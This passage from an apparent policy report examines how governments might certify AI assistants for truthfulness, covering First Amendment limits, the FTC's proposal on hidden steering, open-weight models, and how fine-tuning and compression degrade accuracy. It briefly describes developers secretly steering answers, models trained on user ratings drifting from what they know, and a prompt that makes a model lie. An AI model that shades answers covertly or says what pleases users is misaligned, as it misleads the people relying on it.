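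### Labels, purchases and bans in court

| Obligation | What a court would probably ask | Outlook for the government |
|---|---|---|
| Word or mark reserved by law | Would other uses of it mislead buyers? | Good for a specific mark, poor for the word "truthful" |
| Compulsory disclosure of a score | Is the score factual and uncontroversial, and is the burden reasonable? | Uncertain, but better for a narrow test |
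| Purchasing condition | Does the condition cover only what the government is paying for? | Fairly good |
| Ban on uncertified systems | Is the reason compelling, and would a milder rule work? | Poor for general assistants |

The government can punish misleading advertising, so it could stop a developer from displaying a certificate it never earned. It has less power to restrict accurate claims. In *Peel* (1990), the Supreme Court sided with a lawyer whom Illinois had disciplined for truthfully stating on his letterhead that a private board had certified him as a trial specialist. A state could probably reserve its own seal for assistants that pass its test, but it would struggle to stop Tally from advertising a genuine certificate from another certifier, which gives competing certifiers some protection.

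Forcing a company to publish a score is harder to defend than stopping it from lying about one. Under *Zauderer* (1985), the government can require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what they sell, as long as the requirement is justified and not too burdensome. The case concerned a lawyer who advertised "no legal fees" for unsuccessful claims but didn't mention that clients might still owe court costs. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply this lenient test to a California law that made pregnancy clinics post notices about state-funded services, including abortion.

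A court's ruling could therefore depend on the wording of the disclosure. "Tally answered 5% of these 2,000 housing questions incorrectly in October" states a fact about a product, while "Not certified as truthful" is closer to an admission of guilt. In 2015, a federal appeals court struck down a rule that made some companies report that their products had "not been found to be" free of minerals from the war in Congo, objecting that the rule made companies condemn themselves.

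Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF think even compulsory benchmark scores would be problematic today, because many benchmarks don't measure what they are supposed to. They are more open to requiring developers to publish model cards and the instructions they give their systems. They also say that calling a whole language model "accurate" makes no more sense than calling a search engine accurate. A falsehood rate on a defined set of questions avoids this objection, because it applies to particular answers.

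The government has more freedom as a buyer. The three groups accept that it "may well be permissible" for the executive order on truth-seeking models to govern what federal agencies buy. But in 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made organisations adopt a policy opposing prostitution to receive federal money for fighting HIV, because the rule reached beyond the work the government was funding. By the same reasoning, an agency can set a maximum falsehood rate for the copy of Tally it buys, but would have a weaker legal case for requiring the version sold to everyone else to meet the same limit.

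A ban on uncertified assistants would be a prior restraint, in which the government stops speech before anyone hears it. Courts presume that such restraints are unconstitutional. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state film censorship board, the Supreme Court required the censor to prove its case, decide quickly and get a prompt ruling from a court. A regulator that kept Tally off the market for six months while the developer tried to prove its truthfulness would fail all three requirements. A law that let Tally launch and penalised its false statements later would avoid this problem, but a court would still have to decide whether the government may punish them.

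The government would have a better chance with a narrow technical tool. In product liability cases, courts have treated aeronautical charts as products, like a compass. But in 1991 a federal appeals court refused to treat a mushroom guide as a product after two readers ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. These cases suggest that an AI system that only calculates drug doses would get less First Amendment protection than one that discusses any subject, though they weren't First Amendment rulings on licensing.

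### The FTC's proposal on hidden steering

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The order required the FTC to explain within 90 days when federal consumer law overrides state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". The FTC released a proposed policy statement on 1 July 2026, almost four months late. Its members voted 2–0 to request comments (FTC, 2026).

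The FTC enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to their decision. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) explains how the FTC would apply this to AI. Developers have told customers, openly or by implication, that their systems try to answer faithfully and accurately. A developer that secretly steers answers towards another goal may therefore be deceiving them. It can avoid liability by disclosing the goal, but a line buried in the terms of service may not be enough.

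Suppose Tally's developer secretly trains it to understate tenants' chances on appeal, to please the housing offices that pay for it. The developer might be liable under the proposal. If Tally made the same errors because of the limits of the technology, the developer would be liable only if it had misrepresented how often they occur. So the proposal isn't a truthfulness standard, because an assistant that gets 30% of its answers wrong by accident could comply, while one that gets 1% wrong because of secret steering might not. The FTC would also have to establish what the developer intended, which a truthfulness certifier doesn't need to know.

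Under the proposal, a misleading falsehood rate on a label would be a clear target for the FTC, much as Workado's accuracy claim was. An assistant that declines to answer contested questions should say so, because, according to the law firm Spencer Fane, the FTC's examples of hidden steering include avoiding politically sensitive topics without telling users.

Kevin Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, stresses that the legal theory covers claims about AI models, not statements the models generate, so a company could sell an openly left-wing chatbot. But he doubts that the FTC can infer a promise of neutrality merely from the sale of an assistant. In a case about tractors whose fuel could spray out, the FTC refused to treat a company's silence as deception because that approach would have had almost no limits. A broad theory of implied promises could also extend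 well beyond politics, for example to assistants that recommend advertisers' products.

The FTC argues that obeying a state law is no defence to a charge of deception, and that Section 5 overrides state laws that conflict with it. Its main example is Colorado's AI law, which aimed to prevent discrimination. Colorado had already replaced that law when the proposal came out, but the FTC raises similar concerns about its replacement.

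### Objections to the proposal

ICLE agrees that the FTC can act against false advertising but doubts that the statement identifies much of it. OpenAI says accuracy "will never reach 100%", and Anthropic, Google and others also warn users about errors. ICLE regards a slogan such as Grok's "truth-seeking AI companion" as ordinary sales talk. It also expects competition to hurt slanted systems, and notes that in 2024 Google quickly revised its chatbot after public criticism of ideologically charged false outputs.

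The warnings answer a complaint about accidental errors better than one about secret steering, because "this assistant may make mistakes" doesn't tell a tenant that the developer wanted the mistakes. Competition doesn't help much either if nobody discovers the steering. However, the FTC's evidence about what customers expect is thin. It claims that more than 90% of the time, people accept AI outputs without checking them, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026). That shows how much harm a hidden slant could do, but people may skip checking because it takes time, not because they believe the answer is neutral.

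ICLE knows of no state law that prevents a company from also obeying Section 5. A developer that changes its system's answers to comply with a state law can tell its customers so. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) goes further, arguing that obeying state laws can't be deceptive because reasonable customers expect companies to follow the law, including laws against discrimination. It adds that only Congress could override the state laws in this way, and that Congress has already declined to. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a bill a ten-year halt on enforcing state AI laws.

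EPIC and ICLE seem to have the stronger legal argument about state laws, partly because the FTC names no state law that requires a false statement. NCLC's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* also disputes the assumption that correcting bias makes a system less accurate. If a tool wrongly rates reliable tenants from one group as likely to miss rent payments, fixing that bias makes it more accurate. The FTC's concern would be stronger if a state required an assistant to misreport a statistic.

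The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) calls the proposal an important step and wants it to cover hidden foreign influence by requiring assistants to tell users when an answer relies heavily on a hostile government's media. This would reveal where a claim came from without an official having to rule on whether it is true. Bilal Sayyed (2026) of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, supports the principle that AI products get no exemption from Section 5, though he thinks other parts of the statement depart from the FTC's usual practice.

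The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) was open for comment until 31 July. As of early December, the FTC doesn't appear to have adopted a final version. Adoption wouldn't make it a binding rule. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) notes that a policy statement is normally the least binding kind of agency guidance. A court would still have to accept the statement's legal theory in an actual case.

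### Should developers have a legal duty to tell the truth?

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell make the most developed case for a general duty in *Do Large Language Models Have a Legal Duty to Tell the Truth?* (2024), which mainly concerns European law. They use "careless speech" to mean answers that sound helpful and confident but contain factual errors, misleading references or biased information. Each error may be too small for anyone to sue over, but they argue that over many years the errors could degrade a society's knowledge and make it more uniform.

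"Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?" (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) finds that EU law imposes truth-related duties only in limited areas, and proposes a broader duty for providers of both specialised and general-purpose models. As precedents, it cites the duties of scientists, teachers, archives and libraries, and a German case over defamatory suggestions from Google's autocomplete. Providers would have to align their models with the truth through open, democratic processes, so that companies don't decide alone what is true.

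The account of the harm is persuasive, because neither lawsuits nor voluntary labels deal well with errors that most people never notice. The precedents are less convincing as models for a general duty, because each covers a limited setting. For example, a court can decide whether an autocomplete suggestion defamed a particular person without deciding what every user should believe about economics.

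The strongest objection to the proposal is that a duty covering every subject needs someone to enforce it on every subject. Democratic processes are good at deciding which errors matter most or who should sit on a panel, but much worse at establishing facts, since a majority can be wrong and an elected government has an interest in some of the answers. A single enforced standard could also produce the uniformity the authors fear if every developer trains its system towards the same reference answers.

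A narrower duty would keep much of the benefit. The law could require developers to measure errors, correct reported ones within a fixed time and keep their systems from sounding certain when the evidence is weak. It could set a maximum falsehood rate only for subjects with settled answers.

### The argument over the federal truth-seeking rule

The rule that federal agencies should buy only "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral models shows how quickly a truthfulness standard can become part of a political dispute. Its defenders have a reasonable case, since the government has to choose its software somehow and taxpayers shouldn't have to pay for an assistant that hides its developer's politics. The executive order behind the rule cites an image model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, which most people would call inaccurate whatever their politics. The order also lets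 a vendor reveal ideological judgements by disclosing its system prompt, the standing instructions it gives a model.

Critics object that the order names ideas such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as ideological, and that these ideas come from one side of American politics. A vendor that wants to keep its contracts may make its system avoid these subjects, even where there is good evidence to report. The FTC proposal strengthens this worry because it would extend a similar idea from government purchases to the private market. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF warn that a future FTC could use the same power against a model's answers on climate science or vaccines.

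Requiring accurate answers that admit uncertainty is a sensible purchasing condition, but the list of disfavoured ideas makes it harder to trust the officials who would apply it. An agency could keep the accuracy requirement and avoid much of this distrust by using a published test that an outside body marks. There may be political support for this, since Evans and colleagues suggest that some powerful groups would accept limits on their own AI systems if their opponents had to accept them too.

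### A checklist for compulsory standards

A compulsory test should leave out any question whose answer fails the first check below. If a scheme fails any of the other checks, the government should keep it voluntary until somebody fixes the problem.

| Condition | What to check | How it could work for Tally |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed answers | Do qualified people who disagree about policy give the same answer independently? | Tenants' groups and landlords' groups each pick five housing lawyers. The certifier drops any question on which more than one of the ten disagrees. |
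| Published questions | Can outsiders inspect every question, reference answer and source? | The certifier keeps the questions secret until the test is over, publishes them all and writes new ones for the next test. |
| Appeal | Can someone who didn't write the answer overturn it quickly? | The developer or any tenant can challenge an answer. The panel publishes its reasons, and the developer can go to court before losing permission to operate. |
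| Independence from government | Could an official change an answer, or dismiss a certifier for refusing to? | The certifier's head serves a fixed term, and ministers can't add questions or see them in advance. |
| Independence from developers | Do the companies under test choose, pay or employ the people who mark it? | All developers pay into a common fund, which assigns markers at random. Markers can't hold shares in an AI company. |

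## Deciding what happens to uncertified and open-weight systems

Some systems won't be certified, and a government or buyer has to decide what people may do with them. Open-weight models are the hardest case because anyone can alter them after a certifier has tested the original. Recent experiments show that fine-tuning and heavy compression can make a model much less truthful. The most workable rule makes whoever offers a system to other people responsible for its answers, and exempts research and private use. A ban on releasing uncertified weights would have large downsides and be easy to evade.

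### Why the certificate is missing

"Uncertified" can describe four rather different kinds of system.

| Why there is no certificate | What buyers can know | A reasonable first response |
|---|---|---|
| **Never submitted:** nobody asked a certifier to test it | Nothing from the certifier, though it may be more truthful than certified rivals | Tell users that nobody has tested it |
| **Failed:** it missed the standard | A measured falsehood rate above the limit | Publish the rate and let the developer apply again |
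| **Changed:** the developer altered it after it passed | The old version's falsehood rate | Run a short test on the new version |
| **Open-weight with no single operator:** many people run their own copies | At most, the original's falsehood rate | Find out who offers each copy to the public |

A rule that treats failed systems worse than untested ones could discourage testing. Suppose the limit is 5%, Tally fails with 6%, and an untested rival has a true rate of 15%. If Tally must display "failed" and the rival displays nothing, Tally's developer would have been better off not applying. A scheme can avoid this by publishing Tally's 6%, which many buyers would prefer to an unknown rate, and by barring untested systems from every use that failed systems are barred from.

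If Tally fails certification, its developer has more responsibility in one respect. It has a list of Tally's false answers, so it can't plead ignorance if it keeps selling Tally without correcting the dangerous ones. A lapsed certificate is much weaker evidence of a problem than a failed assessment, since the update that ended it may have fixed an error the certifier found.

### What a certificate for downloadable weights can cover

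An open-weight model, whose weights (the numbers it learned in training) can be downloaded, is in one way easier to certify than a closed service. The certifier can publish a hash, a short code computed from the model file, and anyone who downloads the model can check that their copy produces the same code. Users of a closed service have no comparable way to check which model is answering them.

Two people running identical weights can get very different answers. Suppose a developer releases an open-weight model called Larch. The certifier tests it with a search tool and instructions to say when it doesn't know. Out of 1,000 housing questions, Larch answers 900 and gets 36 of them wrong, a falsehood rate of 4%. A company then downloads Larch and instructs it to answer every question. Larch now guesses at the other 100 and gets 70 of those wrong, so the rate rises to 106 out of 1,000, or 10.6%,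 even though the hash of the weights is the same.

Removing the search tool can do similar damage. If the government raises a benefit every April, a model without search will keep giving the amount in its training data and may have no way to detect that the figure is out of date.

Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on new examples, changes its weights. The hash then no longer matches the certified one, so people can tell that the certificate doesn't apply, but not whether the new model is better or worse.

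A certificate for Larch should therefore name the file, instructions, tools and settings that the certifier used. It would mainly help people choosing a model to build on.

### How fine-tuning changes truthfulness

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues trained small models on 16,000 questions about facts from Wikipedia, half of which the models could already answer. They also set aside other questions that the models had reliably answered correctly, to see whether training would damage this older knowledge.

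Accuracy on the questions set aside for testing peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the main test model learned the new facts. Training the model only on facts it already knew caused no similar drop, so the new facts were responsible rather than fine-tuning itself.

The damage seems to come from new facts that resemble old ones. After learning that a fictional city called Bergadena is in Greece, a model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Even a million facts about random codes did almost no harm. A company that teaches Larch about a new housing authority might therefore cause it to make mistakes about existing ones, and a test that covered only the new authority would not detect those mistakes.

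A careful fine-tuner can prevent most of this. Kaplan and colleagues penalised the model for drifting from its earlier answers, which cut the drop to about two points while the model still learned nearly all the new facts. They also tried ordinary instruction data, in which new facts are only incidental. Standard fine-tuning on that data lowered the score 7.4 points from its peak, but the model ended only 2.6 points below where it started. The experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, so the drops could be quite different for a model the size of today's best.

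Other kinds of fine-tuning can make a model less likely to report the information it has. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) found that fine-tuning often leads models to invent answers instead of expressing uncertainty, although their internal activity still distinguishes questions they can answer from those they can't. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how closely a model's claims followed the information it had, on a scale from 0 to 1. After the model was trained to satisfy users immediately, the figure fell from 0.575 to 0.269, although the model hadn't become much worse at identifying the facts. A company that fine-tuned Larch on users' ratings could get this result without intending to deceive anyone.

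### How compression changes truthfulness

People often compress open-weight models to run them on cheaper computers. One method, quantization, stores each parameter with fewer bits. In *Quantized but Deceptive?*, Fu, Long and colleagues (2025) asked original and compressed models to judge whether simple statements were true.

Going from 16 bits to 4 usually made little difference. At 2 bits, the results depended heavily on the model and the method. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model originally correctly judged 93% of negated statements, such as "The capital of the United States is not New York". One 2-bit version scored 92% and another scored 49%, which is no better than guessing. A 70-billion-parameter Llama fell only from 97% to 95%. In one exception at 4 bits, a Qwen model's score on statements joined by "and" fell from 92% to 74% with one method but was 93% with another. A buyer who saw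 only "4-bit version" on a label could not have known which result to expect.

Fu and colleagues also found that telling a compressed model, before the questions, that it was a dishonest assistant that always lies often stopped it from answering truthfully, even though its internal activity still separated true statements from false ones.

Another way to shrink a model is to delete parts of it. Many current models contain numerous "experts", only a few of which process each word. Yamaguchi, Palucha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Utility and Factual Reliability of Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Models*, removed the experts that mattered least for biomedical text from four models. Moderate pruning didn't immediately make the models less reliable on biomedical tasks, but extreme pruning increased the risk of hallucinations. Outside biomedicine, both usefulness and reliability fell quickly. Moderate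 pruning might therefore invalidate a model's general certificate but not its medical one.

A company that hosts a compressed model may claim that the model performs as well as the original. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 16 published claims of this kind. None had a maximum acceptable difference set in advance, and none included the individual answers that would let a reader check the claim. Singh considers the claims poorly supported but doesn't call any of them false.

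Two versions of a model can score the same while giving many different answers. Singh compared compressed models with their originals in 1,707 pairs of test results. Accuracy was identical in 145 pairs, but in 128 of those the two versions got different questions right. Two versions of Tally could each be wrong 5% of the time, one about opening hours and the other about eviction deadlines.

A certifier can check a compressed copy by giving it the same questions as the original. The number of questions it needs depends on how often exactly one of the two versions is right. For a typical disagreement of 12%, showing that the accuracies are within two percentage points of each other takes about

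(2.4865 × √0.12 ÷ 0.02)² ≈ 1,855 questions.

The figure 2.4865 corresponds to a 5% chance of wrongly passing a copy whose accuracy differs by two points and an 80% chance of passing one with no true difference. Testing the two versions on separate sets of questions would take about 7,700 questions. Narrowing the limit to one point quadruples the number of questions, so a host that releases a new compressed copy every week would have to mark many answers or use a fairly loose limit.

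### Following one model from release to a private computer

Larch's developer can apply for a certificate for the original weights, tested with the recommended instructions and search tool. The developer should be responsible for the accuracy of the result it publishes, for known weaknesses it hides and for any version it runs itself, but it can't reasonably be held responsible for everything other people do with the weights.

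The developer may be the only operator for a short period before it releases the weights. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that the Chinese company Moonshot began selling access to the model on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. A certifier could have used those 12 days to test the model as it would a closed system, while Moonshot could still fix errors before other people had copies.

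The EU's AI Act would help a certifier less with an open-weight model than with a closed one. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, developers of general-purpose models must normally keep documentation that includes evaluation results and explain the model's capabilities and limitations to companies that build on it. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from both duties unless the model poses a "systemic risk". Larch's developer may therefore have no duty to tell a company where the model tends to be wrong.

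The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of one). If Larch uses 50 billion parameters at a time, it would reach the threshold after training on about 33 trillion tokens. The exemption may therefore not cover the largest open-weight models, though the threshold doesn't depend on how often a model is wrong.

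A hosting company then compresses Larch, removes the search tool to save money and sells access. The host can apply for a certificate for this version and is the obvious party to hold responsible for the effects of compression. Larch's developer may not know the version exists. Hosts matter because the strongest open-weight models are too large for most people to run. Amazon's Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which would take roughly 550 gigabytes at 4 bits each.

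Tally's developer fine-tunes Larch on housing documents, adds its own search tool and sells the result to housing offices. Because the developer controls the finished product and knows what tenants will ask, it should apply for Tally's certificate and answer for Tally's mistakes. It could pass some of the cost of those mistakes on to the host if the host had secretly switched to a more heavily compressed copy of Larch, but the host would need to have recorded which file it ran on each date.

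EU law is less clear about this stage. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, points out that the Act doesn't say who must comply when someone modifies a general-purpose model. Under non-binding guidance in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a fine-tuner takes on the duties of a model provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and even then it only has to document its changes.

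That threshold has almost nothing to do with truthfulness. Kaplan and colleagues did their damage with 16,000 short questions. Even if each were 100 tokens long and the model trained on them 50 times, the total would be 80 million tokens, less than 0.01% of the original training for a model trained on a trillion tokens.

The Act's rules for high-risk systems tie duties more closely to who controls the system. Suppose a housing office changes Tally so that it decides who gets a benefit as well as answering questions. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, the office becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the provider's duties, including accuracy. The same happens to a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. According to the wording reproduced in Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*, a substantial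 modification is a change that the first provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. In June, CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported that the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on how to apply this.

After such a change, the first provider has to help the new one. Since July 2026 this explicitly includes telling it about known limitations and failure modes and giving it technical access for testing. The first provider is exempt if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one, so a sentence in the licence may be enough. Companies that supply parts for a high-risk system must also agree in writing on what information they will share. This rule exempts free, open-source tools other than general-purpose models, so a developer like Larch's must work out how to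 reach agreements with people it has never met.

Finally, a tenant downloads a small version of Larch and runs it on a laptop. No one else controls what it says, and the tenant has no reason to apply for a certificate. The AI Act's duties for users of AI systems don't cover purely personal, non-professional use (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). This seems right, because enforcing any other rule would require searching people's computers. If the tenant puts the assistant on a website for the whole estate, other people start relying on it, which puts the tenant in much the same position as Tally's developer.

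### A few capable systems or many

Evans and colleagues expected enforcement to depend on how many AI systems can make plausible statements. If there are only a few, a government can regulate the companies that control them. Customers and the public can also pressure those companies.

All three kinds of pressure weaken when there are many systems. Some of the people who control them won't care about the norm. Users will compare assistants on so many features that truthfulness may not stand out, and some customers will want assistants that lie. A country may also be unable to enforce its law against someone abroad. In 2021, Evans and colleagues thought there would more likely be few systems in the near future and many in the medium term, because other groups often replicated the best results within months.

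In late 2026, few companies can train a leading model, but many can run or alter one. For each open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched its score on a general capability index. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

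The gap isn't new. Raschka calculates that Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025. The gap also varies with release dates. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap has grown by a day every day since.

Neither index measures truthfulness, so an open-weight model could be three months behind overall and still make fewer false statements than the leading closed model. But the gap does indicate how much capability someone loses by evading the rules. A strict rule for closed systems won't stop somebody who wants an assistant that tells customers convenient falsehoods, because they can fine-tune an open-weight model and give up only about three months of progress.

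A short gap between closed and open-weight models also limits how long a government can delay closed models alone. Suppose approval took six months for closed models and open-weight models didn't need it. A closed model ready in January would go on sale in July, but an equally capable open-weight one might appear in April. Users who wanted the best system would move to the uncertified one. The effect would be smaller if open-weight developers learned from closed models after release, because the delay would then slow them too.

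Uncertified systems can also compete on price. Willison reports that Moonshot charged half as much for Kimi K3.1 Pro as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5.5. A certified assistant would have to be noticeably more trustworthy to win over customers who could pay half as much for something similar.

Evans and colleagues suggest that a world with many AI systems could have controlled platforms, or "walled gardens", whose operators admit only assistants that meet a truthfulness standard. An app store could do this, as could a hosting company with a certified section alongside its other models. Users of the platform wouldn't need to look for certificates, and people who wanted other assistants could go elsewhere.

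The platform's main limitation is that it protects only people who use no assistants from outside it. Its operator also gains power over developers, so those it rejects would need a way to appeal. Still, the operator can remove an assistant within minutes, and no government can do that with a file thousands of people have already downloaded.

### Comparing the possible rules

| Rule for uncertified systems | Who must act in Larch's case | Main benefit | Easiest way around it |
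|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | Nobody | Costs nothing and leaves the choice to users | None needed |
| Visible "uncertified" notice | The host and Tally's developer | Warns people before they rely on an answer | Delete the notice from a downloaded copy |
| Exclusion from certain uses | Housing offices, hospitals and their suppliers | Protects people who didn't choose the system | Call the product a general assistant |
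| Responsibility on the host or deployer | The host and Tally's developer | Gives injured users someone to pursue | Operate from abroad |
| Ban on release | Larch's developer | Slows the spread of new weights | Download the weights from a foreign website |

The public can still get information about uncertified systems if they are left unrestricted. Evans and colleagues suggest setting up organisations that try to get deployed systems to state falsehoods and then publish the results, much as consumer groups test products. Such an organisation could test popular uncertified assistants without the developers' cooperation, but it would probably miss the thousands of small ones.

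A notice is easy to add and could help people who would otherwise assume that somebody had checked the system. It should give the reason the system is uncertified, for example "Nobody has tested this assistant" or "Changed since its test in October", because people would soon stop noticing a single word that nearly every assistant carried. Dishonest operators will leave the notice out, so users also need a way to confirm that an assistant is certified, such as a searchable public list. Evans and colleagues make a similar point about AI systems that pose as humans to escape the rules. It may be impossible to stop them, but a certification process could at least prevent them from passing as certified.

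Excluding uncertified systems from certain uses targets the harm more directly. A rule could stop a hospital from relying on an uncertified model for drug doses but still let a student use the same model to write a quiz. The rule has to apply to how the deployer uses the system, because one based on the product's description would be easy to avoid. It can't stop a patient at home from asking an uncertified assistant about a dose.

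Making hosts and deployers responsible covers most of the remaining cases, if each is responsible for what it controls. A host that sells access to Larch knows which file it runs and how it compressed that file. A company that only rents out computers usually doesn't know which model a customer has installed, so it shouldn't have the same duty. The deployer controls the instructions, the tools and what users see.

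Too much liability would lead hosts to drop useful models. A host that expects $50,000 a year in claims over a model that earns it $5,000 will drop that model, even if nearly all of the model's answers are true. A duty to test models, disclose the results and correct reported errors would be easier for hosts to meet than a duty to pay for every false answer, but it would leave some injured users without compensation.

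A ban on release has the weakest case. It might be justified for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, but most false statements are less harmful and easier to correct. A test before release wouldn't guarantee truthful copies, because anyone who downloads the model could fine-tune it or remove its search tool. And since the best open-weight model is Chinese, a ban in the United States or Europe would mainly restrict local developers unless the government also blocked foreign downloads.

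### Exemptions for free licences, small developers and research

The federal purchasing memo M-26-04 exempts language models that agencies acquire under a free, open-source licence, though OMB still tells agencies to check them before use. The exemption makes practical sense because an agency that downloads Larch has no vendor to ask for documents and no payments to withhold. But Larch can mislead the tenants who use it just as badly as if the agency had bought it.

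The memo doesn't specify what the checks should involve. A housing agency could test Larch with the same 2,000 questions it would use for a paid product, using the agency's own instructions and search tool. If the agency develops a model itself, OMB expects it to document the training, the evaluations, the controls and how it handles users' feedback. It is unclear whether fine-tuning Larch would count as developing a model, but the same records would be useful either way. The exemption doesn't seem to apply to an agency that pays a company to host Larch, because the memo also covers models bought through resellers and other intermediaries.

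The EU's exemption is broader but has more exceptions. The AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are prohibited, high-risk or subject to certain transparency duties. Those duties cover systems that interact directly with people, so a free version of Tally would still have to tell tenants that they were talking to AI. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls the exemption surprisingly limited. For general-purpose models, the Commission also requires public weights and a licence without monetisation, so a company that charges for its model loses the exemption.

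Neither exemption depends on how many people use a system or what they ask it, and a system's licence is a poor guide to either. An open-weight system isn't necessarily open-source, since a developer can publish weights under a licence that forbids some uses or requires large companies to pay.

An exemption based on size would protect small developers better, because a test costs them the most per user. Small hosts have the same problem. Moonshot charged $10 per million output tokens for Kimi. At that price, a host would have to sell a billion tokens to bring in $10,000, which would pay for grading 2,000 answers at $5 each. Organic farming has a similar exemption for the smallest sellers.

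A company could divide its business to stay below the limit. If the limit is 10,000 users, 100 versions of Tally with 9,000 users each could serve 900,000 people without being tested. The rule should add together the users of all the services that one company controls, and it could also combine the users of independent services that use the same fine-tuned model through the same host. Independent services that run their own copies would still be exempt, but each would reach relatively few people.

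Cheaper tests would reduce the need for exemptions. When someone fine-tunes a certified model, the certifier already has marked answers from the original. If software could reliably pick out the answers whose factual content hadn't changed, people would only have to mark the rest. If 400 of 1,855 answers had changed, marking would cost $2,000 instead of about $9,300. The certifier should always compare a new version with the one it fully tested, to avoid the gradual drift seen with medical devices.

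Researchers need a different kind of exemption because they sometimes make models less truthful on purpose. Kaplan and colleagues had to damage a model's knowledge before they could show how to protect it. Other scientists may need the damaged model to check such a result, so a ban on sharing failed models would obstruct research on truthfulness. The exemption could require a clear warning on the download page and end when someone offers the model to the public as a source of answers.

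## Matching the obligation to the use and tightening it in stages

A government can impose different obligations on different AI systems. A chatbot that people mostly ask about recipes can have looser rules than an assistant that tells claimants when to appeal, and either set of rules can start out voluntary. Four questions about how people use a system are a sensible starting point for choosing its obligations. The history of security labels for internet-connected devices suggests making simple, easily checked duties compulsory first. A legal limit on falsehoods should wait until certifiers mark answers consistently and test scores match how truthfully systems answer real users.

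### Four questions

1. **How bad is a falsehood that nobody notices?** The worst case matters as well as the typical one, especially if nobody can undo the harm.
2. **Can the user check the answer?** Many users who could check an answer don't, so a regulator should look at what they actually do.
3. **Do buyers have the skill and power to demand proof?** They also need a reason to demand it, which may be missing if someone else suffers from the errors.
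4. **Does the test predict falsehoods in real use?** A certifier can find out by marking a random sample of real answers in the same way as the test answers.

A voluntary label is enough if falsehoods do little harm or users usually catch them. Otherwise, capable buyers can insist on a certificate in their contracts. If buyers are weak or indifferent, a law has to set the requirement, which should normally be a minimum standard. Requiring approval before release makes sense only if the harm is irreversible and each version stays in use long enough to justify the delay.

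All of these options are less useful if the test is poor. Suppose a law bans any chatbot that gets more than 5% of test questions wrong. One chatbot gets 4% of test questions and 9% of real questions wrong, while its rival gets 6% of test questions and 5% of real questions wrong. The law would ban the rival, even though it makes fewer errors in real use. Until the test improves, the government should require developers only to publish their test results and to do things that don't depend on a test, such as correcting reported errors.

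A rough estimate of the harm helps with the first two questions:

harm per answer = falsehood rate × share of falsehoods that users miss × average harm of a missed falsehood

The table applies this to three invented systems. Magpie is a general consumer chatbot, Precis summarises patients' notes for hospital doctors, and Tally answers claimants' questions for a national benefits agency. The numbers are illustrative, and each Precis summary counts as one answer.

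| | Magpie | Precis | Tally |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers per 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| Share that users miss | 60% | 20% | 90% |
| Missed falsehoods per 1,000 answers | 30 | 2 | 45 |
| Average harm of a missed falsehood | $0.10 | $500 | $40 |
| Harm per 1,000 answers | $3 | $1,000 | $1,800 |
| Answers per year | 10 billion | 1 million | 2 million |
| Harm per year | $30 million | $1 million | $3.6 million |

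### Magpie, the consumer chatbot

Most of Magpie's falsehoods are about things like films or homework and do little harm, but a wrong drug dose could kill someone. Users could check many answers with a quick search but often don't. They can't negotiate with the developer, though they can switch to another chatbot.

The test is the main obstacle to a stricter rule. People ask Magpie about all kinds of subjects, so no set of test questions represents its use well, and many of the questions people ask have no settled answer. A general certificate should therefore stay voluntary. The government could still require every chatbot with more than a million users to publish its falsehood rate on a few settled subjects, such as common medicines. If a company builds a medical product on Magpie, that product should be subject to the rules for medical products.

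### Precis, the hospital summariser

A summary that leaves out a penicillin allergy could lead to a patient's death. Doctors can compare the summary with the full record, but they use Precis because they don't have time to read the full record.

Large hospitals are capable buyers because their clinicians can grade summaries and developers would hate to lose their contracts. A certifier can also build a good test by taking real records, removing the patients' names and comparing each summary with its source.

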